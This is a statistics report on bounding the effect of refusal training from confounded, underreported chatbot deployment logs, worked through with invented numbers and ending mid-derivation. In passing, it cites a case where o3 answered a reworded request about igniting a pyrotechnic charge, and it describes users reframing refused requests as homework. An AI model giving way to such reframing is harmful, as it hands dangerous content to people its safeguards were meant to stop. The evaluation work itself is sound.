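# Bounding the effect of an AI safety measure from confounded and underreported deployment logs

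## The question, the log and a running example

Companies that run AI chatbots take measures to stop them from producing harmful text, and both the companies and regulators want to know how much harm each measure prevents. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary use. A company counts the harms in conversations with and without the measure and publishes the difference. This difference is hard to interpret because users often pick the model they talk to, reviewers cannot read every conversation, and some harms go unnoticed. Partial identification, a set of methods from statistics and econometrics, suits such data. It replaces the single estimate with a range containing every effect size that the data and a stated list of assumptions allow.

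This report uses refusal training as its example of a safety measure and calls it "the safeguard". A developer trains the model to answer in full when a request looks safe and to decline when it does not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows how this can fail. OpenAI had trained its o3 model to refuse in this way, and the paper gives it two prompts that ask for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was a little more blunt. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that rewards helpful answers as long as the output stays within policy. Refusal training is therefore not the newest safeguard, but it is simple to describe, and the arithmetic is the same for any measure that a conversation either has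 or lacks.

A deployment log is a company's record of its models in use. For each conversation, it might include the account, the time, the model that answered, and any flag from an automatic classifier, a human reviewer or a user's complaint. In the log, an incident is a conversation with at least one of these flags.

### Harmful outputs, log entries and injuries

In this report, an "incident" is a row in a company's database, but law and policy use the word differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an actual harm and calls a merely potential danger an "AI hazard". In the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the term "serious incident" covers a person's death and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

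This report distinguishes three outcomes: harmful outputs, log entries and injuries. A harmful output is text that the developer's policy forbids. Y = 1 if a conversation contains such text, whether or not anyone recorded it, and Y = 0 otherwise. (Yuan and colleagues measured roughly this when they had a reasoning model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy.) A log entry exists, and L = 1, if someone or something marked the conversation as an incident. An injury is real-world harm to a person.

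A policy violation (Y), a flag in the log (L) and actual harm can each occur without the others. A user who wants weapon instructions and gets them has no reason to complain, so Y = 1 and L = 0. If a classifier flags a chapter of a crime novel, Y = 0 and L = 1. Many people who receive dangerous instructions never act on them, and someone may come to harm after a conversation in which every reply followed the policy.

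The main target is the safeguard's average effect on harmful outputs. The safeguard changes text directly, and a reviewer can judge that text from the transcript, whereas an injury depends on what the user does next, which a log of conversations does not contain. The yes-or-no outcome Y ignores severity, so a vague hint and a complete recipe both count as 1 if both break the policy. Yuan and colleagues found that their newer training made the remaining failures less severe, and Y would miss that improvement. A fall in harmful outputs also does not establish a fall in injuries without a further argument about what users do with the text.

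### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Take one conversation and imagine it twice, with the same user and the same opening request. In one version the model with the safeguard answers, in the other the model without it. Write Y(1) for whether the first version contains a harmful output and Y(0) for whether the second does. Statisticians call these two quantities potential outcomes. Let D = 1 if the model with the safeguard in fact served the conversation and D = 0 if the other one did. Then the outcome that actually occurs is

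Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

The other outcome never happens. The effect on a single conversation, Y(1) − Y(0), is therefore out of reach, and Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) moves at this point from individuals to averages:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Pr[Y(1) = 1] − Pr[Y(0) = 1],

where E stands for the mean over all conversations. A negative value means that the safeguard reduces harm. The second equality holds because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, and a good deal rests on it. Nobody has to see both outcomes of any one conversation; it would be enough to know two rates, the harm rate if every conversation had the safeguard and the harm rate if none had.

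"Every conversation" includes those that the other model served. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study how to evaluate language models from usage records. They define a model's value in the same way, as the mean outcome if the whole target population used it. The average effect is the difference between the two models' values.

An average effect below zero is compatible with some conversations getting worse. The textbook illustrates how individual effects can differ from the average with a heart transplant for twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with the operation and ten without it, so the average effect is zero, yet the operation kills six of them and saves six others. Refusal training could conceivably have mixed effects too, because a user who is refused may present the request as homework and get more detail than the other model would have given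 when first asked.

The notation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that "the safeguard" is one thing, since otherwise Y(1) has no definite value. With real products it often isn't. When Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, the two models differed in architecture, training data and general capability as well as in safety training, so the gap between them reflected all of these differences. They also made a cleaner comparison by training a matched pair that differed only in the safety training. The second assumption is that the outcome of one conversation does not depend on which model served other people. A user who discovers a trick on the unguarded model and posts it on a forum would break that assumption. Both assumptions hold by stipulation in the running example, but they may not hold in a real log.

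### The running example

All figures in this example are invented. A company offers two models that are identical except that one has had refusal training, and users choose between them. The company serves 1,000,000 conversations, one per account.

| Invented data | With the safeguard (D = 1) | Without it (D = 0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of conversations | 60% | 40% | 100% |
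| Log entries (L = 1) | 1,200 | 4,000 | 5,200 |
| Log entries per 1,000 conversations | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |

The plain comparison subtracts one rate from the other, which gives 2 − 10 = −8 per 1,000, or a fall of 80%. The difference and the percentage describe the same finding but can leave quite different impressions. *Causal Inference* gives the example of an outcome that affects 3 people in a million with a treatment and 1 in a million without it. The treatment triples the risk but adds only 2 cases per million people. The ratio measures how strongly a treatment multiplies a risk, and the difference measures how many cases it causes or prevents. If −8 per 1,000 really were the effect of the safeguard, the company would have to apply it to 125 conversations (1 divided by 0.008) to prevent one log entry. The calculations from here on use the difference.

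How far could chance have distorted the −8? Hardly at all. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.002 × 0.998 / 600,000 + 0.010 × 0.990 / 400,000) ≈ 0.00017,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −8.3 to −7.7 per 1,000. With a hundred times as many conversations the interval would run from −8.03 to −7.97. A reader could easily take this for near-certainty that the safeguard works.

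But suppose that a small group of users is determined to get harmful material and succeeds in 20% of conversations, whichever model answers, while everyone else gets none. Suppose these users also prefer the model without the safeguard because it refuses less, so they make up 5% of its users and only 1% of the other model's users. The harm rate would then be 1% × 20%, or 2 per 1,000, with the safeguard and 5% × 20%, or 10 per 1,000, without it. The log would be identical to the one in the table, even though the safeguard would have no effect on anyone. This is unmeasured confounding, in which an unrecorded trait of users affects both which model serves them and how likely harm is.

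### Identification, estimation and bounds

A hundred million conversations would not help to tell a safeguard that works from one that does nothing in this way. Statisticians accordingly separate two problems. Estimation concerns sampling error, the distance between what a finite sample shows and what unlimited data of the same kind would show. Identification concerns whether unlimited data would settle the question in the first place. The textbook warns that the usual confidence interval becomes more misleading as a study grows, since the interval shrinks and the systematic bias does not. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, makes the same point about remedies: an identification problem does not improve with sample size, only with a different and better type of data. At a million conversations nearly all of the difficulty is identification, so the calculations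 treat the rates in the table as exact. (A small audit or a small experiment would bring sampling error back.)

What can one say when the data do not settle the answer? Often something, and a case simpler than the safeguard shows how. Reviewers want the harm rate among 1,000 conversations. They can read 900 of them, and 9 turn out to be harmful. The 100 they cannot read might contain no harm at all or nothing but harm, so

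9 / 1,000 = 0.9% ≤ harm rate ≤ (9 + 100) / 1,000 = 10.9%.

Those two ends are bounds. They are sharp, meaning that the data and assumptions don't justify a narrower range, because each possible count from 9 to 109 results from some way of filling in the unread conversations. Unlike a confidence interval, bounds have no confidence level, such as 95%, and the middle of the range is no more likely than the ends.

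Assumptions narrow the range, but the reviewers have to defend them. If they can defend the claim that at most 4% of the unread conversations are harmful, the upper end drops from 10.9% to 1.3%. If they assume that the unread conversations are just like the read ones, the range collapses to a single value, 1%. Molinari calls this last assumption non-refutable, because only the missing data could contradict it. She advises starting with the range that the data alone allow and then reporting how each added assumption changes it, so that a reader who rejects an assumption knows which range to go back to.

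The same reasoning applies to the effect of a safeguard, because the potential outcome that never happens is also a missing value. James Robins published bounds on average effects in 1989, and the economist Charles Manski did so in 1990, as part of a programme that established partial identification as a field. In 1997 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used computer algebra to derive bounds for studies with an instrument, such as a randomly assigned offer that affects the outcome only by changing which treatment people take. Robins acknowledges in *Analysis of the Binary Instrumental Variable Model* (Richardson and Robins, 2010) that these improved on his 1989 bounds. Applied researchers still seldom use the methods. Maringgele (2025) attributes this to a fragmented literature and a shortage of usable software in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a thesis that compares many of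 the methods by simulation.

### Three flaws in the log

The invented log has three flaws. The first is that users chose their model, which can distort the comparison in more ways than the determined minority above. Jin and Syrgkanis give an example from coding assistants, where the difficulty of a project may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the resulting code works. The plain comparison can also understate the safeguard's effect, for example if worried parents steer troubled teenagers to the model that refuses more, giving it the riskier conversations.

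Reviewers also cannot read some conversations, perhaps because users deleted them or a privacy setting blocks access. The outcomes of these conversations are missing in the same sense as those of the 100 unread conversations, and we have no particular reason to expect them to resemble the rest.

Some harms never reach the log even when the conversation is open to review, because no classifier flagged the conversation and no one complained. If the safeguard also changes how often a harm gets noticed, the logged counts with and without it are not directly comparable.

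We first consider only users' choice of model. Until we account for missing conversations and unreported harms, we assume the log is complete, so L = Y for every conversation and the 1,200 and 4,000 entries are the true numbers of conversations with a harmful output.

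## What can be said when users choose their own model

The log shows how often harm occurred in the 600,000 conversations with the safeguard and in the 400,000 without it. The average effect also depends on two rates that nobody can observe: how often the 400,000 would have contained harm with the safeguard, and how often the 600,000 would have contained it without. Call these unseen rates q1 and q0:

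q1 = E[Y(1) | D = 0] and q0 = E[Y(0) | D = 1],

where the bar stands for "among conversations with". Different beliefs about these two numbers lead to very different effects from the same log.

### What the plain comparison takes for granted

Reading −8 per 1,000 as the effect of the safeguard assumes that the unseen rates equal the seen ones, q1 = 0.002 and q0 = 0.010. The usual justification is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) states it as independence between the potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), and D among conversations with the same recorded traits X. If X consists of country, subscription plan and date, then among conversations that match on all three, the user's choice of model must be unrelated to how risky the conversation would be under either model. If this holds, the analyst can compare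 the two models within each group of matching conversations and average the differences, weighting each group by its share of the total. Adams, in the textbook chapter *Bounds Estimation*, considers the assumption reasonable for an ideal randomized trial and doubtful for most other data.

In the running example, X is incomplete because the log does not mark the determined minority. The safeguard does not affect these users, who account for 26,000 conversations, 6,000 with it and 20,000 without it. If the log marked them, the analyst could compare conversations with and without the safeguard separately for determined users and for everyone else, and would find no difference in either group. The estimate would then be zero, which is correct, instead of −8 per 1,000.

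A little algebra separates the effect from the selection. The average effect is the effect in each group, weighted by the group's share:

average effect = 0.6 × (0.002 − q0) + 0.4 × (q1 − 0.010).

Subtracting this from the plain comparison, 0.002 − 0.010, and collecting terms gives

plain comparison = average effect + 0.4 × (0.002 − q1) + 0.6 × (q0 − 0.010).

The last two terms measure selection, since each compares different users under the same model. The gap between the groups would be 0.002 − q1 if everyone had the safeguard and q0 − 0.010 if nobody had it. For the determined minority, both gaps equal −0.008, so selection accounts for the whole difference. Selection can also make the plain comparison understate a real effect. If parents steer troubled teenagers to the model with the safeguard, q0 might be 0.020 and q1 only 0.001. The average effect would then be −0.0144, nearly twice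 the plain comparison of −0.008, with selection of +0.0064 making up the difference.

### Which users end up with which model

Users who dislike refusals can switch to another model, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from OpenRouter, a platform on which users choose among hundreds of models. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Roleplay also made up about half of all tokens on models whose weights anyone can download, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that lighter content filters attract it. That explanation is plausible, but they could not check it because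 they never saw the text. They relied on an automatic classifier that labelled about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to share data for a discount. They also did not measure harm. Still, a comparison of harm rates between Claude and DeepSeek on this platform would largely be a comparison of programmers with people who write interactive fiction, some of it adult.

Users who stay on an older model are also unusual. On OpenRouter, most users stop using a given model within months, but about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later cohorts. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users found a model that suited a particular job and saw no reason to switch. If newer models refuse that job, requests for it will gradually make up more of the old model's log.

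Sorting appears milder within a single company's range of models. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that paying users chose its most capable model class, Opus, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. In the same report, people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people within the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for model, type of use and country. Anthropic says the gap could reflect learning, but also that experienced users are self-selected and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Adjusting for recorded traits could not distinguish learning from selection.

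Users also adapt what they ask to the model they have. Anthropic describes "a form of selection bias" in its usage data, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect to work. Someone who expects a refusal may never type the request, so the guarded model's log contains fewer such requests and looks safer. Since Y(1) and Y(0) refer to the same opening request, this deterrence counts as selection here, although a company might reasonably regard it as a benefit.

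Sometimes the company, rather than the user, chooses the model. In a September 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, announced tests of a routing system that may switch to a model designed to take extra care when a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics. Riskier conversations then get the safeguard, the reverse of what happens when users switch models to avoid refusals. The system switches models for single messages, so one conversation can involve both models and the variable D no longer has a clear meaning.

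Usage also varies by plan, product and date. xAI's models on OpenRouter served mostly programmers until late November 2025, when free access through consumer apps coincided with a broader mix of uses. Anthropic found in September 2025 that businesses using Claude through its API did more coding and office work, while users of the app did more writing and education. On the app, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that tax questions surge around filing deadlines. If a company released a safeguard in January and compared the months before and after, it would mix all of these shifts with any effect of the safeguard.

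Staggered releases can also leave some groups with only one model. If a country has no access to the guarded model, the log contains no conversations from which to estimate Y(1) there, however well the company records its users' traits. Statisticians call this a failure of overlap. Susmann and colleagues derive bounds for this case by trusting the comparison where both models are available and making worst-case assumptions elsewhere. The width of their range equals the share of conversations in the one-model groups. Such a range can be quite informative for a common outcome but seldom is for a rare one. If a country with 5% of the traffic has only one model, the range is 50 per 1,000 wide, about six times the difference of 8 per 1,000 in the running example.

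### Manski's worst-case bounds

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, worked out what remains if one assumes nothing about why people received the treatment they did. The derivation starts with the harm rate if every conversation had the safeguard. The mean over all conversations is the weighted mean of the two groups:

E[Y(1)] = Pr[D = 1] × E[Y(1) | D = 1] + Pr[D = 0] × E[Y(1) | D = 0].

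Three of the four numbers on the right are in the log. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and E[Y(1) | D = 1] is the observed rate of 0.002, because conversations with the safeguard reveal their Y(1). So

E[Y(1)] = 0.6 × 0.002 + 0.4 × q1 = 0.0012 + 0.4 × q1.

The unseen q1 is a share, which places it between 0 and 1. Inserting the two extremes gives

0.0012 ≤ E[Y(1)] ≤ 0.4012.

The harm rate if no conversation had the safeguard follows in the same way:

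E[Y(0)] = 0.4 × 0.010 + 0.6 × q0 = 0.004 + 0.6 × q0,

0.004 ≤ E[Y(0)] ≤ 0.604.

Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves a formula for the effect with only the two unknowns in it:

average effect = −0.0028 + 0.4 × q1 − 0.6 × q0.

The effect is lowest when q1 = 0 and q0 = 1, and highest when q1 = 1 and q0 = 0:

−0.6028 ≤ average effect ≤ 0.3972.

These bounds are sharp because the two unseen rates belong to different conversations, so the log is consistent with both taking their extreme values at once.

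The two ends of the range are easier to picture as counts. In *Adding covariates to bounds*, Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) write the lower end as the negative of the sum of two shares of all cases, those untreated with the outcome and those treated without it. In the log, these are the 4,000 harmful conversations without the safeguard and the 598,800 harmless ones with it, or 602,800 in a million. At the lower end, the safeguard would have prevented harm in all of the 4,000 and did prevent it in all of the 598,800. At the upper end, it caused the 1,200 harms that occurred under it and would have caused harm in the 396,000 harmless conversations that lacked it, a total of 397,200.

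The width of the range is 1 in every log with a yes-or-no outcome, because each unseen rate can vary by 1 and is weighted by its group's share, and the two shares add up to 1. Before seeing any data, we know only that the effect lies between −1 and 1, so the log halves the width of the range. No log can establish the sign of the effect without further assumptions. The lower end of the range is minus a share of conversations and the upper end is plus a share, so the range always includes zero. Molinari concludes that the data alone cannot determine the sign of an average effect.

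A longer log would give more precise estimates of the two harm rates, 0.002 and 0.010, but would not narrow the possible values of q1 and q0. Recording more about each user doesn't help by itself either. Jonzon and colleagues give an example in which averaging the bounds over a covariate returns exactly the original bound. Similarly, splitting the 4,000 and the 598,800 by country and then adding the countries up again still gives 602,800. A covariate that acts as an instrument, such as a randomized offer of the guarded model, is an exception. Changing the share of conversations with the safeguard shifts the range without narrowing it. If that share were 99%, with the same two harm rates, the bounds would run from about −0.988 to 0.012. The company could then rule out that the safeguard does much damage, but it would know even less about how much good it does.

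The problem is worse when harm is rare. The counts of harm enter the formula only through the −0.0028, and if the log had contained no harm, the bounds would have been −0.6 to 0.4. Nearly all of the range comes from how users divided between the models. The ratio of the two harm rates is even less certain. It could be as low as 0.0012 / 0.604, or about 0.002, and as high as 0.4012 / 0.004, or about 100. The log behind a company's claim of "80% less harm" is therefore compatible with anything from a 99.8% reduction to a hundredfold increase.

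### Adding assumptions one at a time

Few people would believe that 60% of ordinary conversations would turn harmful without refusal training. The worst-case range includes this possibility because it is calculated without any knowledge of the subject. Any knowledge that restricts q1 or q0 narrows the range, and substituting the new limits into −0.0028 + 0.4 × q1 − 0.6 × q0 gives the new endpoints.

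| Assumption | q1 | q0 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.6028 to 0.3972 |
| Harm-rate cap of 4% | 0 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.04 | −0.0268 to 0.0132 |
| Safeguard never causes harm | 0 to 0.010 | 0.002 to 1 | −0.6028 to 0 |
| Riskier users avoid the safeguard | 0.002 to 1 | 0 to 0.010 | −0.008 to 0.3972 |
| Both of the preceding two | 0.002 to 0.010 | 0.002 to 0.010 | −0.008 to 0 |
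| Unseen rates within a factor of 3 of seen ones | 0.0007 to 0.006 | 0.0033 to 0.030 | −0.0205 to −0.0024 |
| No unmeasured confounding | 0.002 | 0.010 | −0.008 |

The simplest restriction, the harm-rate cap, limits the average harm rate of a group whose outcome is unseen, so individual users may be far worse. If a determined minority succeeds 20% of the time and all other users are harmless, a group would reach 4% only if one in five of its members were determined. The range for the effect is now 0.04 wide, equal to the cap. Adams similarly narrows the range in a study of how laws that let people carry guns affect aggravated assault rates in American states. If the rate can be anything from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000 people, the effect lies between about −76,000 and 24,000. If the rate must stay within the range the states recorded, the effect lies between −625 and 334.

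Routing could, for example, break the cap. Suppose a company sends users in crisis to the guarded model until their conversations make up 10% of its total, and half of these would go wrong without the safeguard. Then q0 is at least 5%, and the true effect may lie below the lower end calculated from the cap. Even where the cap holds, it doesn't determine the sign of the effect. The upper end would fall to zero only if the cap on q1 were lowered to 0.7%, since −0.0028 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0. But these users produced harm at a rate of 1% without the safeguard, so setting the cap at 0.7% means assuming that the safeguard would help them.

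Manski's monotone treatment response assumes the sign of the effect. Here it means that Y(1) ≤ Y(0) in every conversation, so the safeguard never causes harm. The harm rate in the 400,000 conversations without the safeguard would then have been at most the observed 1% with it, and the rate in the 600,000 with the safeguard would have been at least the observed 0.2% without it. The upper end of the range for the effect falls to 0, but this is not a finding, because it would be 0 whatever harm rates the log contained. An effect of zero also remains possible. The assumption fails if any refused user tries again with a cover story and gets more than the model without the safeguard would have given. A few such cases would matter little, because the upper end would rise only by the share of conversations in which the safeguard does cause harm.

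An assumption about users can supply the lower end. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) calls it monotone treatment selection and distinguishes it from monotone response, which compares one conversation under two models. Monotone treatment selection compares two groups of users under one model. It assumes that if the same model served everybody, whichever model that was, the users who now avoid the safeguard would produce at least as much harm on average as those who now have it. It follows that q1 is at least 0.002 and q0 is at most 0.010, so the lower end rises to −0.008. On its own, the assumption leaves the upper end at 0.3972.

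Together, the two assumptions place the effect between −0.008 and 0. The plain comparison therefore gives the largest benefit the safeguard can have, so "an 80% reduction" becomes "at most an 80% reduction". The assumptions also imply that the harm rate is no higher with the safeguard than without it, so a higher rate with the safeguard would have refuted at least one of them. The lower rate in the log supports them only weakly, because many other explanations are also consistent with it.

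Whether the selection assumption is believable depends on who chooses the model. It is believable in a market where people who want forbidden text shop around, but backwards where routing or worried parents send the riskiest conversations to the guarded model. If the company assumes the reverse ordering, q1 is at most 0.002 and q0 is at least 0.010, so the plain comparison gives the smallest possible benefit. With the 4% cap, the effect would then lie between −0.0268 and −0.008. The same log can therefore support a benefit of at most 8 per 1,000 or at least 8 per 1,000, depending on what the company assumes about how users were matched with models. In a product where users leave to avoid refusals while the company routes crises to the guarded model, the two effects work in opposite directions and neither ordering is safe to assume.

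Arithmetic mistakes are easy to make at this step. One quick check is that the plain comparison must lie inside the bounds from monotone selection, because that assumption allows the two groups to be equally risky. Adams applies a version of the assumption to the gun laws and reports a range of −76 to 184, then treats the plain difference of −81 as inconsistent with it. The chapter's formulas are wrong here. Under the stated assumption, the lower end is −81 and the upper end stays at 334.

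### Using a recorded trait as a monotone instrument

Monotone selection orders users by the model they chose. Manski and Pepper generalize the idea to any recorded trait that has a natural order. An ordinary instrumental variable requires mean potential outcomes to be equal across its values, an assumption that is often disputed. A monotone instrumental variable requires only that they not fall as the trait increases.

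Earlier policy warnings on an account might serve. The assumption would be that accounts with a warning are on average at least as risky as accounts without one, whichever model serves them. Suppose 100,000 of the million conversations come from warned accounts, that 90,000 of these had the safeguard, and that 600 of the 90,000 contained harm. Even if all of the remaining 10,000 would have been harmful with the safeguard, the warned group's rate under it is at most

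(600 + 10,000) / 100,000 = 10.6%.

Accounts without a warning are no riskier than accounts with one, so the 10.6% ceiling applies to them too. This lowers the upper end for E[Y(1)] from 0.4012 to 0.106 and the upper end for the effect from 0.3972 to 0.102. In general, a group's ceiling is the lowest worst-case ceiling among groups at least as high on the trait, and its floor is the highest worst-case floor among groups no higher on it.

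The gain in this example arises because the riskier invented accounts mostly have the safeguard, which is unusual. If the warned users had mostly avoided it, their ceiling would have been high and would not have helped bound the rest. The assumption can also be false, for instance if a warning frightens people into good behaviour or if the worst offenders open new accounts with clean records. Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, used a test score in this role to study how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. The score did little to narrow the bounds on its own, but the bounds became fairly tight once they added monotone response and monotone selection. With small groups, the calculated range tends to be too narrow, because the method picks the lowest of several estimated ceilings, which is often one that chance has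 pushed down.

### Between full trust and the worst case

The assumptions so far either fix a direction or impose an absolute limit. Sensitivity analysis instead starts by assuming no unmeasured confounding, then gradually relaxes that assumption. Here, each unseen rate may differ from its seen counterpart by at most a factor of k, in either direction. With k = 3, q1 lies between 0.002 / 3 and 0.006, and q0 between 0.010 / 3 and 0.030. The effect is then between −0.0205 and −0.0024, a reduction of between 40% and 93%. This range excludes zero without any assumption about which group of users is riskier or whether the safeguard can cause harm.

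| Factor k | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0080 | −0.0080 |
| 2 | −0.0144 | −0.0042 |
| 3 | −0.0205 | −0.0024 |
| 5 | −0.0326 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.0627 | 0.0046 |

The break-even factor is 5, the ratio of the two observed rates (0.010 / 0.002), whatever the shares. At k = 5, the unseen q1 can be as high as 0.010 and q0 as low as 0.002. Each group would then have the same harm rate under either model, as in the story of the determined minority. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used similar reasoning in 1959 to argue that a hidden trait could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it was many times more common among smokers.

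The statistician Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model (2006) is a formal version of the factor. It limits how strongly a hidden trait may change the odds of treatment. In the log, 600,000 conversations had the safeguard and 400,000 did not, so the overall odds are 1.5. Among determined users the counts are 6,000 and 20,000, so the odds are 0.3, which is lower by a factor of 5. For a rare yes-or-no outcome and no recorded traits, limiting the odds is the same as limiting the unseen rates by the factor k, because Bayes' rule converts one into the other. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (Dorn and Yap, 2024) shows that a factor of 1 means no unmeasured confounding and that an unlimited factor recovers bounds of Manski's type.

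Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares the odds of any two people who look alike in the records, whereas Tan's compares a person's odds with the average for their recorded group. In the example of the determined minority, everyone else has odds of 594,000 to 380,000, or 1.56, which is 5.2 times the determined users' 0.3. The two models give nearly the same factor here because determined users are so few that leaving them out hardly changes the average. Where the hidden trait is common, a "factor of 3" can mean rather different things in the two models, so a company should say which one it used.

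A hidden factor of 5 is hard to dismiss for people who want forbidden text, though I know of no published figure that settles it. The factors for traits that companies record can be much smaller. In Anthropic's March figures, Opus served 51% of paying users' conversations overall and 55% of the computing tasks, so the odds differ by a factor of about 1.2; for educational tasks the factor is about 1.3. But programmers and students have only modest reasons to prefer one model, whereas a person who wants forbidden text has a very strong reason to avoid the one that refuses. The large contrasts on OpenRouter suggest that strong preferences greatly affect which model people choose.

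Different kinds of assumptions can be combined. Someone who accepts a factor of 3 and also believes that riskier users avoid the safeguard can put the effect between −0.008 and −0.0024, which means the safeguard prevents 2.4 to 8 harmful conversations per 1,000.

### Are wide bounds useless?

A range from −0.6028 to 0.3972 will frustrate many readers. *Introduction to Partial Identification*, Mendez's tutorial on a job-training programme, calls worst-case bounds of width 1 "useless for policy". The complaint is reasonable, because a company must decide whether to ship the safeguard, and a range that includes both large benefits and large damage does not favour either choice.

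One of Adams's replies is that even wide bounds rule out some effects, which can be enough if a policy would need an implausibly large effect to be worth its cost. This helps little when the harm is rare, because it was already clear without a log that refusal training prevents harm in fewer than 61% of conversations. The reply is more useful under the 4% cap, which is enough to show that a safeguard is not worth its cost if it would have to prevent 30 harms per 1,000 conversations, whatever users' reasons for choosing their model.

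Manski replies by warning against the "lure of incredible certitude", the temptation to adopt assumptions nobody believes because they give a precise answer. He thinks this practice makes the public and policymakers less willing to rely on science. On this argument, the width of the range is information about the log, and a company that reports only −8 per 1,000 hides it. The company may well have good grounds for a stronger assumption; Manski asks only that it first show the ranges under more credible ones.

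The intermediate assumptions can reasonably seem arbitrary too, since a cap of 4% or a factor of 3 may be no easier to justify than the assumption it replaces. Break-even values avoid the need to agree on a number. For example, a regulator who wants proof that the safeguard prevents at least 5 harmful conversations per 1,000 can set the upper end of the effect's range to −0.005 and solve the formula for the factor, which is about 1.7. People can then debate whether hidden differences between the two groups of users could exceed that factor.

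## Using a staged rollout: the Balke-Pearl bounds

The ranges so far depend on assumptions about why users chose their model. A company that randomizes its rollout can drop some of those assumptions. Suppose the million conversations in the running example came from a staged rollout, in which the company made the guarded model the default for a random half of accounts and left the other half on the old model. All users could still switch models from the menu. Of the users who had the guarded model as their default, 10% switched back to the old one, and 30% of the other users switched to the guarded model.

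| Invented data | With the offer (Z = 1) | Without the offer (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| With the safeguard (D = 1) | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| Harmful conversations among these | 900 | 300 |
| Without the safeguard (D = 0) | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| Harmful conversations among these | 800 | 3,200 |

The two columns add up to the old log's totals of 1,200 harmful conversations with the safeguard and 4,000 without it. The new log adds only the variable Z, which records whether the safeguard was offered.

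### The offer as an instrument

Z is an instrument if it changes which model people use and meets two assumptions. First, the offer is random, and therefore unrelated to how risky a conversation would be under either model. Second, the offer affects harm only through the model used, which is called the exclusion restriction. A conversation with the guarded model must go the same way whether the company made that model the default or the user picked it from the menu. We can check in the data that the offer changes use, since 90% of one half and 30% of the other had the safeguard. However, *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* (Swanson, Hernán and colleagues, 2018) explains that data can sometimes contradict the two assumptions but can never confirm them.

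The lottery rules out the explanation based on a determined minority. If the safeguard made no difference to anyone, two random halves would have the same harm rate, apart from chance. The rate is 3.4 per 1,000 with the offer (1,700 in 500,000) and 7.0 per 1,000 without it (3,500 in 500,000). The gap of 3.6 is about 25 times its standard error, so the safeguard must affect somebody. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this comparison as the way to test for an effect under the fewest and weakest assumptions. But the −3.6 per 1,000 is the effect of the offer, not of the safeguard itself, because 20% of users switched away from the default model the lottery gave them.

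To bound the effect of the safeguard itself, take each half separately and fill in the unseen outcomes, as in Manski's worst-case calculation. With the offer, 90% of conversations reveal Y(1), and the harmful ones among them make up 0.0018 of that half. The other 10% could all be harmless or all harmful under the safeguard, so

0.0018 ≤ E[Y(1)] ≤ 0.1018.

The half without the offer gives a much wider range for the same quantity, 0.0006 to 0.7006. Because the halves are random, E[Y(1)] is the same in both and has to lie in both ranges, and here the first lies inside the second. For E[Y(0)] the half without the offer is the informative one:

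0.0064 ≤ E[Y(0)] ≤ 0.3064.

Subtracting the extremes puts the average effect between −0.3046 and 0.0954. This range is 0.4 wide, compared with 1 for the log without Z.

### Sixteen types of conversation

Robins and Manski had found these bounds, but it was not obvious that they were the best possible. The argument for them treats the two potential outcomes separately and may overlook some combination that the data exclude. Balke and Pearl (2013) settled the question in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 conference paper that went online much later, by listing every possible kind of person.

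With a yes-or-no offer and a yes-or-no treatment, people can respond to the offer in only four ways. Never-takers use the old model with or without the offer. Always-takers use the guarded model either way. Compliers use the guarded model if they get the offer and the old one if they don't. Defiers do the opposite, like a user who would choose the guarded model from a menu but resents having it as the default. A conversation's outcome can also depend on the model in four ways. The conversation can be safe under both models, harmful under both, harmful only under the old model because the safeguard prevents the harm, or harmful only under the guarded model because the safeguard causes it. Combining the two sets of four gives sixteen types, and every conversation belongs to one of them, however complicated the users' motives are.

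The unknowns are the sixteen shares, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. The average effect is a simple sum of them:

average effect = share in which the safeguard causes harm − share in which it prevents harm.

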